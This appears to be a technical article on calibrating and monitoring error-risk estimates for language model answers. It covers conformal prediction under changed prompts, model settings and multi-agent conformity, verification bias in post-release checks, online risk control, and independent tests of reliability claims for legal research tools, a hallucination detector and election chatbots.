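When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some scores that check claims against the reference text still met the target despite the mismatch, but filtering with them deleted many true claims. The same scores behaved differently with two other small models, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M, so a developer could not rely on them to make up for unsuitable calibration data.

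The filter also failed when the answers contained more mistakes. The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. As that share rose, the proportion of filtered answers with no false claims dropped sharply.

A filter's threshold can be too loose when answers contain more false claims than the ones used for calibration, even if the filter catches false claims as reliably as before. Suppose it lets through 2% of false claims, independently of one another. An answer with two false claims then has a 4% chance of keeping at least one, and an answer with seven has a 13% chance.

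Adding enough false claims to the calibration data fixed this. When 25% of the true claims in the test had been replaced, a calibration share of 10% left the result far below target, while shares of 25% and 50% brought it back up. The fix made the threshold much stricter, so the filter removed every claim from far more answers.

### Giving more weight to similar questions

If only the questions change, a statistician can correct the threshold by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This doesn't require labelling any new answers. Ideally, each question's weight is the density ratio, which is how common such questions are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. A kind of question that has become three times as common gets a weight of 3.

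Estimating this ratio directly from text is hopeless, because almost every prompt is unique. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use the meaning of the prompts instead. Their method, DS-CP, needs the labelled calibration questions and a batch of new questions without labels:

1. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
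2. A classifier learns to tell the new questions from the calibration questions.
3. If the classifier gives a calibration question a probability p of being new, the weight of that question is p / (1 − p), adjusted for the sizes of the two groups.
4. The threshold is the smallest score at which 90% of the total weight lies at or below it. The total includes one extra weight, as large as the largest in the calibration set, which always counts as a miss.

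Suppose that 100 of 500 calibration questions resemble the new ones and each have a weight of 3, while the other 400 each have a weight of 0.5. At one threshold, the sets miss the right answer to 20 questions in each group. Without weights, the miss rate is (40 + 1) / 501, or 8%, so the threshold is acceptable. With weights, it is (60 + 10 + 3) / 503, or 15%, so DS-CP must choose a looser threshold.

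Unequal weights also reduce the information in the calibration set. By the formula Lin and colleagues use, these 500 questions provide only as much information as 250 with equal weights.

The researchers tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open models, with a coverage target of 90%. Without weights, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

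DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and left fewer pairs below the 90% target, though the sets grew modestly. Coverage rose most for the pairs that had been furthest below the target and hardly changed for those that had already reached it, so the method did more than enlarge every set by the same amount. Results were similar with two other embedding models and two other classifiers. The study compared DS-CP mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, not with other corrections for changed questions.

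The formal guarantee is weaker than the original. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a gap, which depends on how differently the model scores the calibration questions and the new ones. Measuring the gap would require labelled new questions, which the user lacks. The gap is small if questions with similar meanings get similar scores.

DS-CP can also fail to adjust when all its calibration questions are unsuitable. With the extra weight that Lin and colleagues recommend, the threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If every calibration question is equally unlike the new ones, all the weights are equal, and the threshold is the same as without weights. Lin and colleagues write that the method becomes more cautious when all the weights are low, but with this extra weight it does so only when a few calibration questions have most of the total weight.

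DS-CP computes one threshold for a whole batch of new questions. CoFact instead reweights online, updating the weights as prompts arrive, which better suits a service whose users gradually move to new subjects. Lin and colleagues also suggest an online version of DS-CP, but note that it would need new theory because the weights would change over time. Reweighting, whether online or in a batch, can only use scores that are already in the calibration set.

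### New settings for the same model

Companies often change how they run a model without retraining it. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's raw token scores before the software converts them into probabilities. Changing either can change the probability of the right answer, and therefore that answer's conformal score.

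Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect on eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), which gave 12 configurations. In their main test, the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, and the threshold came either from that configuration or from one of the other eleven. The coverage target was 0.90, and the figures are averages over the eight models:

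| Questions | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the worst mismatch produced a miss rate of 49% against a target of 10%, even though the questions, correct answers and trained model were unchanged. Nothing in the output would have alerted a user. The mismatched sets looked more informative because they contained 4.0 options on average instead of 7.1. On MobileActions, the miss rate stayed close to the target on average.

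A made-up question with four one-token options shows how temperature alone can do this. Suppose that calibration at a temperature of 2.0 led to a rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 42.7% | 27.6% | 17.4% | 12.3% | A, B, C |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | A, B |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% | A |

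The model ranks the options in the same order at every temperature. But if B is the right answer, the set includes it at a temperature of 2.0 but not at 0.5. This affects hard questions most, because the model's first choice on them is often wrong.

On easy questions the effect can be the opposite. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 a model assigns a probability of 90% to the right answer and 10% to a single wrong one. The right answer then gets 98.8% at 0.5 but only 75.0% at 2.0. If calibration at 0.5 produced a rule that keeps only options above 95%, the set will be empty at 2.0.

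This probably explains an odd result on DBpedia-14, a task that is easy for Qwen2.5-7B. When the model ran at a temperature of 0.5, mismatched calibration gave an average coverage of 0.946. Across all four running temperatures, average coverage was 0.567, or 0.220 with the worst calibration for each temperature. The sets in that worst case contained 0.22 answers on average, so more than three quarters were empty. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicts which changes will do harm.

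The paper concludes that changes in quantization and in temperature can each cause a loss of coverage. Its averages don't separate the two causes well, because nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations in the main test also used a different temperature. Coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched calibration averaged 0.648 across all three precision levels of the running model, almost the same as with 4 bits alone. Averaged across the running temperatures instead, it was 0.842. Temperature therefore seems to have caused most of the loss, and a company that changes only the precision may lose much less coverage.

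Software that can read the model's raw token scores can avoid some of this damage by computing the conformal score at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the model uses to generate text. This doesn't work when the score is based on how often each answer appears in repeated samples, because the temperature affects the answers themselves.

### Using the largest threshold

If a company can't tell which configuration will handle a question, it can calibrate each one separately and always use the largest threshold. Raising the threshold never removes an answer from a set, so each set still contains every answer it would have contained with the threshold for the configuration that handled the question. Coverage is therefore at least 90% in each configuration. The company can calibrate all of them with the same labelled questions, which takes more computing but no new labels.

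This restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests. The cost in set size depended on how the model was running:

| Questions | Running configuration | Options per set, matched threshold | Options per set, largest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4 bits, temperature 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 bits, average of four temperatures | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4 bits, average of four temperatures | 2.0 | 3.8 |

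Using the largest threshold made little difference at a temperature of 0.5, because the threshold for that configuration was already among the largest. At higher temperatures, it was far too loose. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have at most ten options, coverage averaged about 98% across the four temperatures, well above the target, and the sets excluded very few options. Sets averaging 3.8 options on CommonsenseQA are hardly more useful, since its questions have only five.

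Pooling the calibration data from all 12 configurations to compute a single threshold takes less work, but it guarantees 90% coverage only on average, not in each configuration. That average guarantee requires the model to run in each configuration as often in use as in the calibration data. On MMLU-Pro at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, coverage with the pooled threshold was only 68.6%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the configuration from the model's probabilities, and then used the largest threshold among the plausible configurations. This should produce smaller sets than always assuming the worst-case configuration. But the method must divide the allowed 10% miss rate between wrong guesses about the configuration and sets that omit the correct answer, so each threshold must meet a 95% target. In the main test, its sets on MMLU-Pro contained 8.6 options, compared with 7.5 for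 the simpler remedy.

None of these methods covers a configuration that the company didn't calibrate. If it later introduces a 3-bit version of the model, the largest of the 12 old thresholds may be too small.

### Answers from other agents in the prompt

In some systems, several models work on a question and read one another's answers before settling on a final one. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested whether a threshold calibrated on a model working alone still holds in such a system. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from a science exam and from TruthfulQA. They then received the same questions with answers attributed to other agents.

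| Other agents' answers | Coverage, target 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| All wrong, and all the same | 74% |
| Mixed | 94% |
| All correct | 94% |

Only the first row matches the calibration conditions, so the other three results had no guarantee. Coverage fell only when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer. In that case, it fell to about 86% with a 95% target. It barely fell with a 99% target, but the threshold was so loose that the sets excluded almost nothing.

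Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with invented figures. A calibrated rule builds a set from every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 42%. Working alone, the model gives the right option 55%, so the set contains it. After reading the other agents' wrong answers, the model gives the right option 25% and a wrong option 70%, so the set contains only the wrong one.

The average loss in coverage is a net figure. In one of three runs, the set lost the right answer in 19.8% of cases and gained it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 points. Hu and Su found a somewhat larger fall, to 69.8%, with six models and seven types of task.

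The 74% is also an average over models with very different coverage. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Mistral 7B, but 90% for Gemma 2 9B. Larger size didn't ensure better coverage, since Qwen2.5-32B reached only 63%. High confidence when working alone didn't predict good coverage either. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B gave right answers nearly the same average probability when alone, 74% and 75%, but that probability fell by different amounts after they read the wrong answers.

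The practical effect depends on how often all the other agents make the same mistake. If they did so on 5% of questions and coverage was 94% on the rest, overall coverage would be 93%. The true figure would probably be lower, because agents are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when a question is hard, and ordinary coverage is often lower on hard questions too.

Calibrating under the same conditions restored the guarantee. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to get a single prediction. Its coverage had fallen to 76%, but returned to 90.0% when they set the threshold using prompts that also contained unanimous wrong answers. This lowered the minimum probability for keeping an option from 10.3% to 0.9%, so the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

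The models were misled as easily as before, but the sets became large enough to include the right answer again. The restored guarantee also applies only to prompts like those in the new calibration set, so the operator has to know in advance what the other agents' answers will be like.

### Why reweighting cannot repair a changed score

Reweighting the calibration questions, which would take less work than collecting new scores, has no effect here. A question's weight is how common it is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. Hu and Su used the same questions for both, so every weight is 1 and the weighted threshold is identical to the old one. In their tests, coverage was the same with and without weights.

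In the illustration, the right option has a recorded probability of 55% in the calibration set. The weight can change how much this record counts, but it can't change the 55% to 25%. A statistician could force the threshold down by giving extra weight to questions on which the model did badly, but nothing in the questions indicates how far down it should go.

Changing the language model's settings after calibration causes the same problem. DS-CP's embedding model produces the same 384 numbers for a question at a temperature of 0.5 as at 2.0, because the question's meaning hasn't changed. The argument that DS-CP's coverage gap will be small assumes that questions with the same meaning have the same distribution of scores. New settings violate that assumption even when the old and new questions are identical.

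Reweighting is meant to correct for changes in the prompts, but it would not help here even if the other agents' answers were counted as part of the question. A calibration set of models working alone contains no prompts with those answers to give more weight to, and the density ratio for the new prompts would require dividing by zero. Standard weighted conformal prediction would then return every option, which is valid but useless. DS-CP could instead give all the calibration questions equally tiny weights, and would then return the same threshold that produced 74% coverage.

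## How an estimator is checked after release

Once an estimator is in use, checking whether its threshold still works requires judging whether new answers are correct. This is harder than on a benchmark because users' questions don't come with reference answers. AWS notes in *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS* that financial firms often learn whether an answer was right weeks or months later, for example when a borrower repays or defaults. By then the provider may have replaced the model, so the results apply to the old one. Reviewers also mostly see answers that the tool flagged or a user disputed, which aren't typical of the rest.

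### Errors among the accepted answers

Suppose an estimator flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers find that 200 of the flagged answers are wrong. If they check nothing else, every known error is one that the tool flagged, so it seems to have caught 100% of the errors. The reviewers then draw 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers at random and find 6 wrong. That is 2%, which implies about 180 errors among the 9,000:

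share of errors caught = 200 / (200 + 180) = 53%

The 95% interval for the 2% rate runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, or from about 83 to 386 missed errors. The tool therefore caught between 34% and 71% of the errors. With four times the sample and the same 2% rate, that range would be 43% to 62%.

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results in each group up to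 all its patients gives about 67 detected cases out of 117, or 57%.

The correction depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. This instability is hard to avoid, because the better an estimator is, the fewer errors a sample of accepted answers will contain. Even if all 300 sampled answers had been right, the true error rate among accepted answers could be almost 1%. The tool would then have missed about 90 errors and caught only 69% of all errors.

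Extending results from checked answers to all answers assumes that only the estimator's score influenced which answers were checked. User complaints break this assumption, because people dispute answers that look wrong to them. A company should investigate disputed answers but include them in the random sample only if the draw selects them.

Counting an accepted answer as right unless somebody complains would make an estimator look more accurate than it is, because every error that users fail to notice would count as a correct acceptance. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the medical equivalent, differential verification, in which patients with negative results get a different reference test. If that test is worse, the test being evaluated looks better than it is, both at finding disease and at ruling it out in healthy people.

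### A checking procedure

Clinical researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on the population it was developed for, from external validation, which tests it on a different but related population. *From bedside to bench* reports that models that perform well in internal validation often rank and calibrate worse on other populations. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* says calibration is more likely to worsen than ranking, and warns that people can mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reject the label in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

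A benchmark result is therefore only a starting point for a company whose users ask other questions. The company can run its own external validation as follows:

1. Record the versions of the model and the estimator, the prompt, the settings and any documents that the system searches. Keep them fixed during the check, and don't pool verdicts from before and after a change.
2. Fix the threshold, the definition of an error and the criterion for success before anyone sees the verdicts. If the criterion is that the 95% interval for errors among accepted answers must stay below 3%, the tool in the example fails, although its estimated rate is 2%.
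3. Draw a random sample of the accepted answers and have people grade them without seeing the scores. Graders make mistakes too, so some answers need a second opinion.
4. Report the results by topic and user group.
5. Compare the tool with a constant risk and with answer length.
6. Repeat the check after every change to the system, and at regular intervals in case the questions have changed.

The definition of an error in step 2 can affect the result more than the tool does. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a reported error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

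Step 4 requires more labels than estimating a single overall figure. If one group accounts for 5% of accepted answers, a random sample of 300 accepted answers will include only about 15 from that group. Wang (2026) calculates in *The Verification Tax* that checking calibration in such a group takes 20 times as many randomly drawn labels as checking it overall. Drawing a separate sample from the group avoids most of the extra labeling.

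For step 5, each of the 300 sampled answers gets a weight of 30, because it represents 30 accepted answers, and each flagged answer gets a weight of 1. With these weights, the verdicts give an error rate of 3.8% for all 10,000 answers. Assigning a 3.8% risk to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.037. Even if the tool had assigned the observed rates, 20% for flagged answers and 2% for the others, its score would be only slightly better, at 0.034.

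Flagging the longest answers can come closer to the tool's performance. Suppose the 1,000 longest answers include 120 of the 200 flagged errors and two of the six sampled ones. Each sampled error represents about 30 errors, so flagging by length would have caught about 120 + 2 × 30 = 180 errors, or 47%. The tool's 53% isn't clearly better, since a single sampled error changes the length figure by several percentage points.

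### Warning signs that need no labels

Because verdicts are slow and expensive, companies also monitor numbers that software can compute immediately. AWS recommends tracking the average size of conformal prediction sets. In its demonstration, Llama 3 8B answered three batches of multiple-choice questions, the last of which included 40 difficult ones. Between the second and third batches, the average set grew from 1.7 to 2.3 options and accuracy fell from 77% to 62%.

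However, AWS had picked the 40 questions because the model was least confident about them, and low confidence makes the sets larger, so the demonstration doesn't show that set size would reveal errors the model makes confidently. Sets can even shrink when coverage falls, as they did on difficult exam questions in the temperature and quantization tests described earlier.

Wang proves a general limit on checks that use no true labels. Two systems can have the same questions, answers and stated confidences even though one is well calibrated and the other is not. Such a check must give both the same result, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The limit also applies to a judge model without reference answers, however capable. The proof concerns the worst case, and a judge can still be useful if someone has measured its mistakes, but measuring them requires labels.

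A company can also rerun a fixed set of labelled questions on a schedule, as in AWS's design. This takes little effort and can help the company notice that a provider has changed the model, but it can't reveal errors on topics that users have only recently begun to ask about.

### Reviewing doubtful answers and spot-checking the rest

Random checks of accepted answers can also set the threshold. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, limit the share of all errors that escape review, which was about 47% in the example above. A person reviews every answer whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. Whenever a review finds an error, the threshold changes by

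η × (1 − π − α) / π

where η is a step size, π is the probability that this answer would be reviewed, and α is the permitted share of escaped errors.

People review every answer below the threshold and spot-check the rest. With α = 10% and a spot-check probability of 5%, an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η, so people review slightly fewer answers. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η. This change is much larger because each such error represents about 20 errors among the accepted answers. The decreases and increases balance when one error in ten escapes review.

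The guarantee needs no assumptions about the questions or the quality of the confidence score. A poor score leads to more reviews but doesn't break the limit. However, the guarantee only keeps the gap between the actual and permitted shares to at most (1/η + 1/0.05) divided by the expected number of errors. With η = 0.01, that is 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 errors and 32 points after 380, so the guarantee is weak for a system that seldom errs. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all answers. Its margin would be 1.2 points after 10,000 answers.

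Three versions of the approach were tested on four labelling tasks, including GPT-4o's labels for the political leaning of news articles. The share of escaped errors generally stayed close to the target, although one version exceeded it somewhat on a set of images. All versions assume that the reviewer is always right. An error that the reviewer overlooks reaches the user and leaves the threshold unchanged.

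### Late verdicts

If verdicts arrive late, a company may be unable to track every answer until its verdict comes in. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, simulated this with 3,610 open questions, whose verdicts arrived 30 questions later on average. For each question, the system produced a set of answers, and its loss was low if at least one of them shared most of its words with a reference answer. The target average loss was 0.3.

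One policy tracked only the most recent answers. When it could track one, two or four at a time, the loss stayed close to 1, the worst possible value, because the system dropped nearly every answer before its verdict arrived. The policy reached the target only when it could track 16 or more. Wang and Simeone's method instead picks answers at random, tracks some of them for much longer, and gives more weight to verdicts that it was unlikely to receive. It stayed close to the target when it could track eight.

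Late verdicts may also reflect conditions that no longer hold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) proposes judging how much a delay matters by dividing it by the time for which past errors remain informative. By this measure, a three-month delay matters little if users' questions change over several years, but a lot if they change every month. The ratio explained performance well in one kind of simulated time series and less well in two others. The paper did not test language models.

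### Updating the limit after every answer

Some methods adjust their threshold continuously. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) examines one that predicts an upper limit for the risk of each answer. On questions with known answers, the risk is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A violation is an answer whose risk exceeds the limit, and the target violation rate is 10%. If the limit is high, the system can abstain or ask for a review.

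PromptShift-CRC sets the limit from the risks of past answers, giving more weight to answers to prompts similar to the current one. If the current prompt is unlike earlier ones, it relies more on the most recent answers. With a step size of 0.02, each violation then lowers the permitted violation rate by 1.8 percentage points, which makes the next limit more cautious, and each answer without a violation raises the rate by 0.2 points. The changes cancel out when one answer in ten is a violation.

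This update guarantees the long-run average for any sequence of prompts. After about 2,300 answers, the violation rate must be within two points of the target. Opoku and Banahene prove that this holds however the method weights past prompts, so a good average is no evidence that the weights help. They therefore measured violations in the 150 steps after each abrupt change in five kinds of synthetic stream, with 30 runs of each:

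| Method | Violations overall | Violations after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set once | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Recent answers, no update | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Recent answers with the update | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| DtACI, which combines several step sizes | 9.1% | 7.9% |

The update made most of the difference, and weighting by similarity added almost nothing. Results were similar on streams made from three benchmarks and the outputs of small models. When GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts of varying toxicity, violations after a change were 14.4% with a limit set once, 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC, and 9.3% with the update and a long window of past answers. On MMLU exam questions, every updating method met the target, but the limits were so high that the system would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions. (An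 earlier version of the paper used benchmark streams that contained no model outputs, and Opoku and Banahene now draw no conclusion from those.)

PromptShift-CRC also reports how far the current prompt is from the past prompts it relies on. Measuring this "prompt drift" requires no labels, but high drift does not reliably indicate more violations. The tenth of prompts with the highest drift had a violation rate 2.4 points higher than the rest on MMLU, but 4.4 points lower on the toxicity prompts.

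The method needs a risk score after every answer, which for factual questions means knowing the correct answer each time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that online conformal methods typically make this assumption. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs only some of the correct answers, revealed at random with a fixed probability, which random audits could supply. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) replaces correct answers with user reactions such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These are easy to collect, but a user who believes a false answer may well approve it.

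### Recalibrating on a fresh sample

A company that can't label answers continuously may still be able to label one batch after conditions change. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of such a batch to train an "audit model", which predicts where the old model will fail, and the rest to set a conformal threshold. Software does the audit, so no person reviews the answers afterwards.

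Suppose the old model gives a 99% probability that an image shows a tumour, but the audit model gives this classification only a 60% chance of being right. One version of the method then replaces the old probabilities with 60% for a tumour and 40% for no tumour, which makes the prediction set more likely to include both labels.

Ordinary conformal prediction also reaches 90% average coverage if its threshold comes from the fresh batch. The audit model adds better coverage on the cases that the old model handles badly. In one test, a tenth of the tumour images came from a hospital absent from the old model's training data. When the old model was unreliable, ordinary prediction sets contained the right answer too rarely. The audited sets contained it more often in those cases and were about the same size on average.

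The tests used 200 to 5,000 labelled examples, all synthetic data or images, not text from language models. The examples must come from the new conditions, and Zhou and colleagues leave continuously changing conditions to future work. A company using the method would therefore need another labelled batch after each further change.

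## Reliability claimed and reliability observed in products

Buyers of a finished product can rarely run the checks described in the last section. They usually have the maker's statements about reliability and, for some products, tests by outsiders. Direct evidence about an error-risk estimator must include both the risk or limit that the product stated for a set of answers and the number of those answers that were wrong.

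Two tests described earlier meet this standard. Jev's most confident answers were wrong about as often as its stated confidence implied, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were wrong far more often than implied. Both tests concern a model's confidence in its own output, so they provide no evidence about products that check another model's answers. The hallucination calculator has too few published examples to count as a third test.

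A product's overall error rate is only indirect evidence of how well an estimator works. If a chatbot got a third of its answers wrong, an estimator that assigned a 90% risk of error to the wrong answers and 5% to the right ones would still be very useful. The tests of legal software, voting information and simple questions below compared answers with the truth, not with a stated risk, so they can show that a promise about a product was too optimistic but not that an estimator was wrong.

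### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and 2024, sellers of legal research software added language models to their products and advertised that the resulting tools did not make things up. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools and compared them with GPT-4. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them in advance so that nobody could drop any after seeing the results, and graded the answers by hand.

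An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked proper citations. Every other answer counted as accurate. The approximate figures below follow from the published ones, because the three categories add up to 100%:

| Product | The company's wording | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
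|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | 65% | About 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" | 42% | About 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | "all the responses are based on the expert resources of Practical Law" | Under 23% | Over 60% | About 17% |

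With about 200 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 23% for a rate of 17%, and 27% to 40% for a rate of 33%. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between these rates and the "nearly zero" that a Thomson Reuters executive claimed for the Westlaw product in February 2024. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

The LexisNexis promise covers only linked citations, and an answer can be wrong even if its link leads to a real court decision. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real decision, so checking only that the citation is real would not have caught the error. The researchers tried this question before they built the test set and left it out of the results. A 17% hallucination rate is compatible with the literal promise, but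 a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably expect true answers.

The *Casey* example also shows a weakness in retrieval-augmented generation, which all three products use. In this method, software searches a database and puts the documents it finds into the model's prompt. Magesh and colleagues point out that most search systems pick documents by textual similarity, but a legal document's relevance also depends on its date and jurisdiction. An estimator that compared the answer with the retrieved opinion would miss the error too, because *Casey* does support what Lexis+ AI wrote.

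The products also differed in how often they gave a complete answer, which the hallucination rates don't show. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of the remaining Lexis+ answers were hallucinations, compared with over 40% for Ask Practical Law AI and 44% for Westlaw. By this measure, which resembles a selective error rate, the two Thomson Reuters products were about equally unreliable. The comparison is rough because "incomplete" includes answers without proper citations, which users still saw and may have believed.

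The researchers designed their questions to find weaknesses, so the rates don't apply to typical law firm work. The rates are also for the products as they were in 2024. But the study is still a useful example of how to test a marketing claim, because the researchers defined what counted as an error, fixed the questions beforehand and reported refusals separately.

### The 96.4% in a detector's description

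Some products check the answers of other models. HaluGate, which vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes, is a detector for use with open-source software that runs language models. According to the description, it "catches unsupported claims before they reach your users". It works in three steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the user's prompt asks for facts. If not, the software skips the other steps.
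2. A second model compares the answer with data that the answering model obtained from a tool, such as a database, and marks every token that the data don't support.
3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the same data. If the data support the passage after all, the software removes the mark. Otherwise it classifies the passage as contradicted or merely unsupported.

In vLLM's example, a tool returns the correct construction dates (1887–1889) and height (330 metres) of the Eiffel Tower, but the model answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate marks "1950" and "500 meters" as contradictions.

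The highest accuracy figure in the description, 96.4%, measures how well the first step's classifier recognises prompts that need checking, not how well it finds false statements. For the second step alone, vLLM reports an F1 score of 59% and acknowledges that this step misses nearly half of all hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false alarms.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With a precision of two thirds, an F1 of 0.59 means a recall of about 53%. For every 100 hallucinations, the second step flags about 53, misses about 47, and raises about 26 false alarms. The third step examines only what the second has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't find the hallucinations the second step missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, the F1 score would be only 0.69.

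A lower cut-off in the second step would catch more hallucinations but leave more false alarms for the third step to remove. The three steps together could then be considerably better than the second alone, but vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole system. Its description therefore includes no test of the promise to catch errors before users do.

Catching an error also doesn't necessarily keep it from the user. In vLLM's example settings, HaluGate adds a warning to the response header and passes the answer on. Users will see the false height of the Eiffel Tower unless the application reads the header and acts on it. Developers can choose to block such answers instead. If a factual question involves no tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and labels it as unverified.

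HaluGate also gives a confidence for its verdict, 0.92 in the Eiffel Tower example. vLLM doesn't report how often verdicts with that confidence are right, so developers should treat the number as a score rather than a probability.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of chatbots and AI search tools. The seven products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions came word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and concerned 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported several error rates:

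| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How, when and where to vote | A stated fact was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| How, when and where to vote | The answer could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

The 13.9% became the best-known result after McQue (2026) covered the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. An estimator that gave every voting answer a 6% risk of error would look well calibrated if only content that could mislead a voter counted as an error, but it would understate the risk by more than half if any outdated or inaccurate fact counted.

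The differences between products were larger still. On voting questions, a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. Displaying "14% risk" beside every answer would then be right on average, but would show less than half the true rate for Claude and about twice the rate for those four.

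These differences could also make a poor estimator look good. Under the same assumption, and with the same 7% rate for each of the other four products, a tool that knew only which product had written an answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.70, even though it could not rank two answers by the same product. Anyone who validates an estimator on answers from several products should therefore also report the AUROC for each product separately.

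*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that a study had found nearly a third of the chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. Comparing this with the later figure of 13.9% is not a safe way to show that the chatbots improved during the autumn. An incomplete answer can be accurate in everything it states, so part or all of the difference may come from the definition.

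Failures to answer also varied by language. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish versions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English versions. An error rate computed only from the answers given would not reflect this difference.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface that developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

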